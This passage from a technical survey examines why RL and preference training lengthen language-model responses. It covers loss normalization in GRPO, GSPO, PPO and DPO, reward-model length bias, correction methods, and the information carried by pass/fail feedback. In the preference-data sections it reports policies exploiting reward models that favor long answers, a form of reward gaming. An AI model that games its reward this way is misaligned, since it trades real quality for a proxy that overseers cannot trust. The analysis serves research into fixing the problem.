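An alternative explanation for longer responses is that a negative advantage makes the end-of-text token less likely. A single update on a wrong response does have this effect, but it also makes every other token in that response less likely, and correct responses make the end-of-text token more likely. With a constant divisor and on-policy samples, these changes in the end-of-text token's probability cancel on average unless stopping at that point affects the chance of success.

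### Removing the bias from GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on competition math with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Responses became longer under both methods while the reward was rising quickly. They kept growing under GRPO after the reward began to level off, but Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter while maintaining accuracy. In a second comparison, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model given extra math pretraining, GRPO again produced longer responses than Dr. GRPO.

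Dr. GRPO removes the length divisor and also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. The second change could affect length too, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the length divisor.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison of averaging the loss within each response and pooling, because it keeps the division by the standard deviation in both cases. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, averaging within each response made training unstable, and wrong responses became much longer than right ones. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning, training was stable with both methods.

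They attribute the difference to how much response lengths varied. More variation in length makes GRPO's token weights more unequal. At the start of training, the standard deviation of length among responses to the same prompt was 110% of the mean for the base model and 45% for the other model.

The same study suggests that long wrong answers need to be in the training data. Nohara and colleagues tried a version of a method called GFPO that sampled 16 responses to each prompt and trained on only the eight shortest. Responses grew longer than with pooling. They hypothesize that filtering out long responses also removed the penalties on long failures.

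Yu and colleagues pooled for a similar reason. Very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition, which GRPO penalized too weakly, and the model learned too little from good long solutions. In their experiments, pooling slowed the growth of both length and entropy but had little effect on accuracy. When they added techniques to GRPO one at a time while training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, pooling raised the AIME 2024 score from 41 to 42, while all the techniques together raised it from 30 to 50. Their reward also penalized responses longer than 16,384 tokens, so the loss was not the only influence on length.

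Pooling is still used. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default algorithm, and *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026), which trains a model to understand short video dramas, keeps the pooled loss but omits another part of DAPO. The choice of training responses can also affect length bias. In *R2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept GRPO's division by length and still reported less length bias after making the sampled responses more varied.

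### Removing the bias from GSPO

GSPO also divides by length, because its ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The logarithm of that ratio is an average over tokens, so its gradient contains a factor of 1/T for a response of T tokens. Liu, Yin and colleagues remove this factor by multiplying each response's loss term by the response's length, a method they call length-unbiased sequence policy optimization (LUSPO).

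The table compares the two methods on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, both trained on math problems.

| Model | Method | Average length (tokens) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7 | 59.2 |
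| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6 | 76.3 |

Removing the bias made responses longer here, the opposite of what happened with Dr. GRPO. GSPO's clipping probably explains the difference. It dropped more wrong responses than right ones, so the remaining bias mostly favored short right answers. Dividing the loss by response length can therefore lengthen responses under one clipping rule and shorten them under another.

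The training data also affected length. When Liu, Yin and colleagues used GSPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model for images and text on a set of science and chart questions, its responses got shorter and shorter. Adding harder math problems to the data made its responses grow longer, even though the loss was the same. LUSPO still did better on the combined data, averaging 45.9% on six benchmarks against 43.6% for GSPO, so its advantage didn't depend on GSPO shortening the responses.

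These gains are good evidence that GSPO had been making responses too short for the tasks. They are weaker evidence that equal token weights assign credit better, because a model that writes 50% more may solve more problems just because its responses are longer. Lengthening GSPO's responses by another method, such as a small reward for length, would help separate the two explanations.

### How λ below 1 affects length in PPO

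PPO has another source of length bias, which comes from the setting λ in generalized advantage estimation. With λ below 1, the error in the critic's last prediction affects mainly the tokens near the end of the response. Fatemi and colleagues show that if the critic's other errors are small, the average loss per token is roughly proportional to

$$-\frac{\delta_T}{(1-\lambda)\,T}$$

where δ<sub>T</sub> is the final reward minus the critic's last prediction. At λ = 0.95, the weights on δ<sub>T</sub> add up to about 20 in any long response. If δ<sub>T</sub> is −0.2, the average is 0.04 for 100 tokens and 0.004 for 1,000. They conclude that PPO favors long responses when the reward is negative and short ones when it is positive.

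The formula mixes two effects, because the T in the denominator comes from averaging over the response. A low average loss alone also doesn't show that the update will lengthen responses, because the update depends on how advantages differ between possible next tokens.

Even without the division by length, λ can still affect response length. Suppose a problem is unsolvable, every response gets a reward of −0.5, and the critic always predicts −0.3. With λ = 0.95, if the policy stops now, the end-of-text token gets an advantage of −0.2. If it writes another 20 tokens first, the current token gets only 0.95<sup>20</sup> × −0.2 = −0.07. Continuing has the higher advantage, so the policy learns to delay stopping. With λ = 1, both choices get −0.2, so this incentive to continue disappears.

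The effect depends on the critic being wrong. If the critic learned to predict −0.5, all the advantages in the example would be zero. If it underestimated the reward for right answers, stopping early would look better than continuing. Yuan and colleagues studied critics with a different error, low values for unfinished text, and responses shrank in those runs even though λ was also 0.95.

Fatemi and colleagues tested their account by using PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Responses grew longer as the loss fell. The average loss falls with length by arithmetic alone, so the correlation doesn't establish what caused the growth. But every response received the same reward of −0.5, so the growth can't have come from longer responses being correct more often. This is strong evidence that PPO can lengthen responses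 without improving accuracy, at least on an extreme training set.

With GRPO, however, all the advantages were zero on unsolvable problems, so only the KL penalty affected the policy, and responses collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. On sets of AIME problems that the model solved between 16% and 38% of the time, responses became shorter and more accurate under both PPO and GRPO.

### How much of the growth is useful thinking?

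DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating examples, became well known partly because its responses grew steadily longer during training. DeepSeek treated the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Samineni and colleagues argue that the growth is mainly an artifact of giving every token the same credit while dividing the loss by response length.

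The evidence comes from training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a number puzzle. Under GRPO, correct responses became only slightly longer during training, while incorrect ones first became shorter and then much longer. The simplified procedure produced the same pattern when it used both correct and incorrect responses, but lengths stayed roughly constant when it used only correct ones.

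This fits the bias toward long wrong answers. However, the experiment didn't vary the divisor, so some other effect of training on wrong answers could be responsible. As accuracy improved, the wrong answers also came from fewer puzzles. If those puzzles were harder, they would have needed a longer search anyway.

R1-Zero's response lengths are harder to explain as an artifact. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 competition problems, measuring response length in characters.

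| Responses | Base model | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

Right and wrong answers both grew about eightfold, although dividing the loss by length should have lengthened wrong answers more. Wrong answers were also about 1.7 times as long as right ones before reinforcement learning began, so a gap in length doesn't prove that the loss is biased. The comparison is imperfect because R1-Zero solved harder problems that the base model had failed, and these probably needed longer solutions. A habit of writing more after a mistake could also spread to right answers if the model can't reliably distinguish them from wrong ones. Even so, the bias explains the excess length of wrong answers better than it explains the whole eightfold increase.

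Responses also grew under Dr. GRPO, which is another reason to doubt that the divisor explains all of the growth in length. Dr. GRPO uses a constant divisor, so the most likely cause of steady growth is that longer responses were correct more often during training.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, tested a case in which the length bias should be unusually strong. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on only right responses or only wrong ones, so the opposite effects on length couldn't cancel. They then limited test responses to 8,192 tokens to measure how much each model depended on longer ones. With standard GRPO, the limit lowered AIME 2024 accuracy by 5.3 points for the model trained on wrong responses and 3.8 points for the one trained on right responses. Removing the length bias changed these drops to 4.9 and 3.7 points. On AMC 2023, another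 contest benchmark, the drops went from 4.8 and 2.4 points to 4.2 and 2.6.

Mu and colleagues conclude that their findings about right and wrong responses don't depend on the bias. Their results support this, although the gap between the two models shrank by about a fifth on AIME and more than a quarter on AMC when the bias was removed. Part of the extra dependence on long responses may therefore have come from the bias, but most of it remained. The test is indirect because they don't report response lengths with and without the bias.

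Response length can also change for reasons unrelated to reasoning or averaging. When Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with 16 update steps per batch, its responses became shorter and its accuracy fell. With one step per batch, responses grew steadily and accuracy did not fall. They suspect the difference came from a growing mismatch between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model.

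Models can often reason well with much less text. Fatemi and colleagues gave two models distilled from R1 a second phase of PPO on only eight problems, all of which the models could sometimes solve. The average response of the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, and that of the 7-billion-parameter model from 5,249 to 3,149. Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because of a multiple-choice science benchmark. On the three math benchmarks, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points, so some of the lost text did help.

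Nohara and colleagues searched for the best response length by training many versions of three models with length penalties of different strengths. In many cases, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then leveled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base with a penalty scored 24.7% with responses of about 6,600 tokens, while the version trained with pooling and no penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000 tokens. Removing most of GRPO's length bias therefore did not stop responses from growing past the length that gave the best accuracy.

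The longer responses still contained useful reasoning. When Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem, the most frequent answer was right more often as responses grew longer, even where the accuracy of a single response had stopped improving. Individual answers had become more scattered, so more of them differed from the most frequent answer even as that answer became more likely to be right. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four math benchmarks, the accuracy of two models did not peak. Qwen3-4B-Base kept improving over the whole range of lengths, from 13.3% to 21.5%. The length at which longer responses stop helping therefore probably depends on the difficulty of the problem.

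## Verbosity learned from preference data

The length effects in the previous section appear even when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. When the reward comes from human preferences, the preferred response is often the longer one, and the policy's responses can grow for three reasons. Raters and reward models may prefer length itself. Preferred responses may also be longer for another reason, for example because they contain more useful detail, and the policy may learn the length without the detail. Finally, DPO sums a log-ratio over every token, so the lengths of the two responses affect how easily training can fit a pair.

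### How much of PPO's gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal et al. (2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD consists of dialogues with machine-generated preferences. They grouped responses by length, in 20-token ranges, and measured how much the reward rose within each group, where length barely varies. They attributed the rest of the gain to longer responses.

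| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward for the same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The preference data favored long responses only moderately, but the reward models favored them strongly. Singhal and colleagues traced this to a minority of easy pairs. The reward models gave the two responses in most pairs nearly equal scores, and their confident predictions, including most of the confident mistakes, favored the longer response.

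The method counts anything that comes with extra text as a length gain, including useful detail, so the 2% for WebGPT doesn't mean the other 98% was padding. The Stack model was also close to its length limit before PPO, which left it less room to gain reward by writing more.

In a second experiment, PPO used a reward that depended only on length. The resulting models won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons against the model before PPO on the three datasets, while ordinary PPO won 58%, 58% and 63%. Training for length changed more than length, so a judge's preference for long answers can't fully explain these results. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight samples from the original model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers averaged 141 tokens and the length-trained model's averaged 118. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the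 policy had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53% and 51%.

### Why small length gaps doubled DPO's responses

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it lengthens responses too. Park, Ermon and colleagues (*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, 2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on the TL;DR summaries. Preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones (79.6 versus 75.7 tokens for dialogue, and 37.9 versus 35.2 for summaries). Yet the trained models' responses were about twice as long as those in the data, and a weaker KL penalty made them longer.

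The doubling looks out of proportion to the data, but a rough calculation suggests that the training goal itself can explain much of it. Suppose the pairs come from the reference model and the differences in reward are small. The average length gap between preferred and rejected responses is then about equal to the covariance of length and reward. The factor e<sup>r/β</sup> in the formula for the best policy raises the average length by about that covariance divided by β. Therefore

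$$\text{extra length} \approx \frac{\text{average preferred length} - \text{average rejected length}}{\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, the 2.7-token gap in the summaries becomes 27 extra tokens, on top of about 36. The 3.9-token gap in the dialogues becomes 39 extra tokens, on top of about 78, and probably more because dialogue lengths have a long tail. The estimate also explains why a smaller β gives longer responses. It is not specific to DPO, so PPO and REINFORCE should magnify the gap in the same way if they optimize the same objective.

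To find the cause, Park and colleagues compared the implicit rewards with response length. The two had little or no relation on responses from the dataset, but on the policy's own responses, length explained 30 to 46% of the variance in the rewards. They concluded that the policy was exploiting the implicit reward outside the range of its training data. However, part of this correlation follows from how the implicit reward is defined. Each token's log-ratio, averaged over the policy's own responses, is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. The sum of the log-ratios therefore tends to grow with the number of tokens, whatever the policy has learned about length.

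### What summing over tokens adds

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, attribute part of DPO's verbosity to its loss. Suppose β is 0.1, the implicit reward of the rejected response stays at zero, and that of the preferred response has to rise to 2. Each token must then become 49% more likely on average if the preferred response has 50 tokens, but only 4% more likely if it has 500.

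Two alternatives to DPO reduce this difference. SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{T}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Its loss includes a set margin by which the preferred response should outscore the rejected one. SamPO (Lu et al.) keeps DPO's log-ratios but uses the same number of tokens from each response. If one response has 500 tokens and the other 50, it draws 50 tokens at random from the longer one and ignores the rest in that step.

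The table shows how much the preferred response gains on the rejected one when each of its tokens becomes 4% more likely.

| Loss | Preferred 500 tokens, rejected 50 | Preferred 50 tokens, rejected 500 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (β = 0.1) | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| SamPO (β = 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| SimPO (β = 2) | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The sum in DPO doesn't by itself favor long responses. Making every token of a 500-token rejected response 4% less likely also produces a lead of about 2. If the preferred response were longer in half of the pairs, these effects should largely cancel, so the sum matters mainly when the data is already unbalanced.

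Lu and colleagues also argue that pairs with a long preferred response contribute more to the update. This is true at first, because the update has a term for each token. But DPO gives a pair less weight as the preferred response's lead over the rejected one grows, so these pairs also lose their influence sooner.

Lu and colleagues split UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, into pairs whose preferred response was longer and pairs whose preferred response was shorter. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model separately on 27,000 pairs of each kind. With DPO, the model's average score on five benchmarks was 51.0 when the preferred responses were longer and 40.6 when they were shorter. With SamPO, the scores were 50.8 and 49.7. This is good evidence that the sum makes DPO sensitive to length, though the benchmarks measured accuracy rather than verbosity.

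Meng and colleagues found that SimPO depends on dividing a response's log-probability by its length. Without this step, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers, fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. DPO scored 15.1% without dividing by length, so the result doesn't show that DPO needs the same correction. At an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, a 100-token response totals −50 and a 400-token response totals −200. A loss based on these totals has to raise the longer response's probability enormously before it scores above the shorter one. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability, so both responses start training at zero.

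The correlation between response length and average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without division by response length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO. But this correlation is a poor predictor of actual response length. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with each method, its responses averaged 1,837 characters after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO, both slightly shorter than before training.

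### Probability on endless text

Preference datasets contain only finite responses, but a language model can assign probability to text that never ends. Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, argues that this matters in both the token-level and bandit framings. In the token-level framing, endless text is an episode that never finishes. In the bandit framing, the optimal policy must divide its probability among all possible responses, even though each preference pair contains only two finite ones.

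Endless strings can have a large total probability even if each one has a negligible probability. Suppose the chance of stopping is 1/4 after the first token, 1/9 after the second, 1/16 after the third, and so on. The model can stop after any token, but the chance that it never stops is 1/2. This matters for DPO because it often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. That probability must move to text outside the dataset, and the DPO loss does not require that text to be short or to end.

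Malladi also points out that the DPO derivation needs the partition function Z(x) to be finite, which isn't guaranteed if the reward keeps growing with length. Suppose the reference model stops with probability 0.01 after each token, so its responses average 100 tokens, and β is 0.1. A reward of 0.0005 per token raises the best policy's average length to about 200 tokens. A reward of 0.001 per token raises it to about 20,000, and a slightly higher reward makes Z(x) infinite, so no best policy exists. Limiting either the length or the reward keeps Z(x) finite. Software always imposes a length limit, so the practical risk is very long responses.

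The same essay offers a justification for dividing by length. It assumes that a language model labels the preferences and that its reward for a response is the length T times the quality per token, r*. Training should then optimize only r*, and setting r* to log π(y | x)/T leads to a loss like SimPO's. Malladi acknowledges constructing the argument backward from its conclusion. The argument also has a sign problem, because multiplying that r* by T gives the log-probability of the whole response, which usually falls as the response gets longer, whereas the labeling model was supposed to favor length.

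### The same preferences under PPO, REINFORCE and DPO

With the same reward and KL penalty, all three methods have the same optimal policy, so any difference in verbosity must come from how they move toward it during training. PPO and REINFORCE keep sampling new responses, and the reward model's length bias affects every score. REINFORCE gives every token in a response the same credit, so when longer responses score higher, its updates on average lower the probability of stopping.

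PPO with an accurate critic would assign credit directly to the decision to stop. Suppose the policy stops with probability 0.1, and continuing would add 0.5 of reward for length alone. The end-of-text token then has an advantage of −0.45, and continuing has an advantage of +0.05. With finer credit assignment, the policy would learn the length bias faster, because the fault is in the reward and not in how training divides it among tokens.

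DPO never scores new text during training. The model learns when to stop only from the end-of-text tokens in the preference pairs, and its behavior beyond the lengths in the data depends on how the network generalizes.

No experiment appears to train PPO, REINFORCE and DPO on the same length-biased preferences and compare them at equal KL divergence. Singhal and colleagues' PPO runs and Park and colleagues' DPO runs used different models, data and penalties. The closest comparison may be the dialogue runs by Ahmadian and colleagues, in which PPO's responses were about a third as long as REINFORCE's, possibly because PPO was failing. Matching the KL divergence would be important, though length isn't just a by-product of drift, since Park and colleagues produced models with similar response lengths and quite different divergences.

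### Reward models can now err in the other direction

Developers have since curated preference data to remove the bias toward length, and some reward models now have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math. For each problem, it compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length, about 170 to 180 words, and then with a wordier version of the correct answer, about 480 words long. An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy, while several newer models chose it less often.

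The measured length bias also depends on the method. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer models, gave higher rewards to longer responses on RewardBench 2, with a correlation of 0.27, even though Fein and colleagues count it among the models that overcorrect. Long responses in a benchmark may be better on average, and they tend to contain more of other features that a reward model might favor. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) therefore measures paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks separately from length.

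*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite responses at different lengths while trying to keep the content the same. For 47.4% of nearly 50,000 pairs, a 3-billion-parameter reward model reversed its choice in more than half of the rewritten comparisons. The researchers had selected pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, so the figure doesn't apply to preference data in general.

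### Correcting the reward

The simplest remedy is to balance the data. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter. On Stack, the PPO model trained with balanced data averaged 148 tokens per response, compared with 257 for the standard PPO model, and won 57% of comparisons against it. On WebGPT, balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

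ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and uses only the quality output in reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues reimplemented ODIN on a 3-billion-parameter model and compared it with their own method, which adds training pairs made from the rewritten responses. The table shows the results after PPO, in comparisons against Llama 2 7B.

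| Reward model used in PPO | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.0 | 28.5 | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 12.2 | 11.3 | 1,026 |
| Trained on rewritten responses | 37.2 | 32.6 | 1,118 |

Both ODIN and the rewritten pairs halved response length, but only the rewritten pairs improved quality, while ODIN lowered it. The size of the improvement is surprising because the new reward model was right on only 50.6% of pairs in the original RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%. The clearest change was on pairs in which people preferred a much shorter response. The model's agreement with them rose from 25% to 49%, so it had gone from favoring length to roughly ignoring it. The method also added more than 400,000 training pairs, many of which contrast a response with a deliberately worse version, so removing the length bias may not explain the whole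 gain.

Other methods adjust a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues found the direction in its internal representation that separates wordy from concise answers, and removed it. When they used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 responses, length-controlled win rates rose for four of the five models, and average accuracy on math problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) retested an earlier correction that fits the overall relation between length and reward and subtracts it. The correction lowered the average strength of the correlation across prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models now scored shorter responses higher, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. Training depends on comparisons within a prompt, so a correction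 that works only across prompts can make the policy worse. Length-controlled win rates fell for two of the models and rose for two others.

Penalizing length directly can also reduce accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. Responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, dropped from 56% to 41%. The model also expressed more confidence, and its confidence became less predictive of whether it was right. Runs without the penalty showed none of these changes. Shorter answers leave less room for hedging, which many reward models already score lower. But this experiment used the Skywork reward model that was already biased against wordy answers, so the result is better evidence about unnecessary penalties than about correcting a reward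 model that favors length.

### Correcting the loss

Park and colleagues' remedy for DPO adds the difference in length to the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)+\alpha(T_w-T_l)\big)$$

With α at 0.01, a preferred response that is 200 tokens longer starts with a lead of 2, so the pair has a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.5. If the preferred response is 200 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.88. The remedy changes how much each pair counts in training, but not how credit is distributed within a response.

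The corrected DPO loss made responses much shorter, with no significant change in win rates at the same β, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favor long answers. In a longer dialogue run, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its responses had almost doubled in length. The corrected run kept improving and finished with a higher win rate and responses about half as long. Meng and colleagues later tested the same loss in four setups, where its length-controlled win rates ranged from 0.6 points below DPO's to 2.3 points above.

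Lu and colleagues compared several losses on the same UltraFeedback data. The table shows average length in tokens and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Tulu 2 13B: tokens | Win rate (%) | Llama 3 8B: tokens | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 262 | 10.0 | 421 | 22.9 |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0 | 422 | 23.2 |
| DPO with length term | 250 | 13.4 | 377 | 27.4 |
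| DPO averaged over tokens, then rescaled | 283 | 14.5 | – | – |
| SimPO | 336 | 7.8 | 375 | 31.3 |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6 | 375 | 32.0 |

The fourth row is the cleanest test of dividing by length, because it keeps DPO's reference model. Dividing by length removed most of the extra length and lowered the score by half a point. SimPO's results range from the worst in the table to nearly the best, which suggests that its settings matter a lot. DPO added no length on the Llama model, so the large gains from SimPO and SamPO there can't come from undoing verbosity caused by DPO.

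*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a loss that reduces the influence of the extra tokens in long responses made responses 10 to 40% shorter and improved performance. But shorter responses aren't always better. When Lu and colleagues trained the Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues, SimPO's responses averaged only 15 tokens. Where the preferred response promised to supply some links, the model just wrote "Sure!". GPT-4 still chose SimPO's responses over those of the model before preference training 79% of the time, compared with 74% for DPO's responses, which averaged 250 tokens.

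## How much data each kind of credit needs

Finer credit is meant to let the policy learn the same thing from less data, whereas the remedies for verbosity change what it learns. Researchers count data in at least four ways, and a method can look efficient by one count and wasteful by another.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Judgments of which response is better | Responses that the policy writes later, during training |
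| Sampled responses | Responses that the policy writes during training | Their length, and often any extra continuations |
| Training steps | Updates to the parameters | The text and computation behind each update |
| Compute | Generation, scoring and training | The cost of human labels |

VinePPO needed fewer training steps than PPO, but its sampled continuations add a great deal of text to each step. The amount of data counted also depends on when counting starts. The Kempner Institute's *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* presents A\*-PO, a method that samples one response per prompt during online training because it has already estimated the values. Counting only the online responses would leave out the data used for those estimates.

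### One bit per verdict

A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, whether the response has ten tokens or a million. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the verdict carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. In supervised learning, by contrast, every token of the training text can carry information.

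Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies this argument to a run on 10,000 math problems with 32 responses each, which supplies at most 320,000 bits. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small number of added parameters. The smallest version for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model adds 3 million parameters, almost ten times the number of bits, and in reinforcement learning it did as well as training all the weights. In supervised learning, small versions fell behind once the dataset was large enough. These results fit the argument well, but they show that the required change was small, not that the verdicts limited the speed of learning.

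A pass/fail verdict gives even less information per token when training agents. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that tasks that frontier systems complete half the time would take more than a million output tokens, so the verdict would give less than one bit per million tokens.

The limit applies to token-level credit too. A critic trained on the same verdicts can pool information from earlier responses and use what its network learned in pretraining, but it can't get more than one bit from each verdict. Sampled continuations add information because each one gets its own verdict, and human labels for individual steps add information too. A reward model's score can carry more than one bit, though much of it may be noise.

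A few bits of feedback can improve a model a lot if it already succeeds fairly often. As a rough guide, suppose training turns a policy that solves a problem with probability p into one that writes only its successful responses, in the same relative proportions as before. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits. For p = 1/8, that is 3 bits, and each verdict supplies 0.54 bits, so about six responses would be enough in principle. For p = 1/1000, it is about 10 bits, and each verdict supplies 0.011 bits, so the policy would need nearly 900 responses.

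*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, reaches a similar view from the observation that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps. It argues that the few bits reinforcement learning provides all concern the task, while most of what next-token prediction teaches has little to do with it. As evidence, it notes that imitating the model's own successful responses works less well, even though imitation provides a signal at every token. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the model wrote those responses itself. The only new information in them is that they were judged successful, so imitation has no more bits to work with than reinforcement learning does.

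### When outcome feedback is about as good as step feedback

One bit per response might still be enough if the totals from many responses reveal what each step was worth. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that they can, under certain conditions. Their procedure starts from stored responses, each with only a total reward. It looks for a function that scores individual steps so that the scores add up to the observed totals as closely as possible, uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards, and then runs any algorithm that needs step rewards. For a policy π, the error in its estimated average reward is at most about

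$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where H is the number of steps, n the number of responses, |𝓡| the number of scoring functions considered and δ the probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage: it is the largest factor by which π takes some action in some state more often than the policy that produced the data.

Errors in step scores could cancel. A scoring function might overrate the steps before some point by 0.3 and underrate the steps after it by 0.3, and every total would still be right. But if other routes lead to the same state, and the function misjudges those routes by a different amount, their totals are wrong and the error shows up in the fit.

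The theorem assumes that the true reward is a sum of step rewards, that one of the candidate functions matches it, and that the data covers whatever the new policy might do. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback is statistically no harder than step feedback, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, H. Those factors are large here, since the bound on n grows with H³ at a fixed accuracy, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by eight.

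A more serious limitation is that C can be very large for text, where the state is the whole prefix. Suppose the old policy chooses at random between two moves, 20 times in a row, and the new one always chooses the first. If the state records only how many moves have been made, each action is at most twice as likely under the new policy, and C is 2. If the state records every earlier move, as a prefix does, the last state and action together contain the whole sequence, which is 2<sup>20</sup> times as likely under the new policy, so C is about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their analysis of DPO, and point to robotics as a setting where the result is more useful. For token prefixes, the theorem gives similarly weak guarantees for outcome and step feedback, but it doesn't show that they work equally well in practice. It also concerns a procedure that learns step rewards,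 so it doesn't justify broadcasting the total to every token.

The paper's second result applies when one can sample continuations. It shows that using any policy's advantages as step rewards leads to the same best policy as the original reward, as potential-based shaping does in general. Using expected rewards (Q) instead can change the best policy. Suppose move a leads to a choice between success (a reward of 1) and failure (0), and the current policy chooses at random. Move b leads to a reward of 0.9 whatever follows. Adding up Q gives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for a followed by the right choice and 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 for b, so training would prefer b. Adding up advantages puts a followed by the right choice ahead by 0.1, the same difference as in the original reward.

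Jia and colleagues' theorem covers stored data. For a policy that gathers its own data, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm whose sample requirement is proportional to H³ and to a related coverage measure. The paper also describes a two-step problem in which outcome feedback needs exponentially more samples than step feedback as the number of features that determine the reward grows. The difficulty comes from having to work out two unknown rewards from their sum, since two steps are too few for length to be the cause.

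### DPO against PPO

Unlike DPO, PPO normally trains on new responses from the current policy. This difference could also explain the results of comparing the two methods, which people often read as a test of whole-response against token-level credit.

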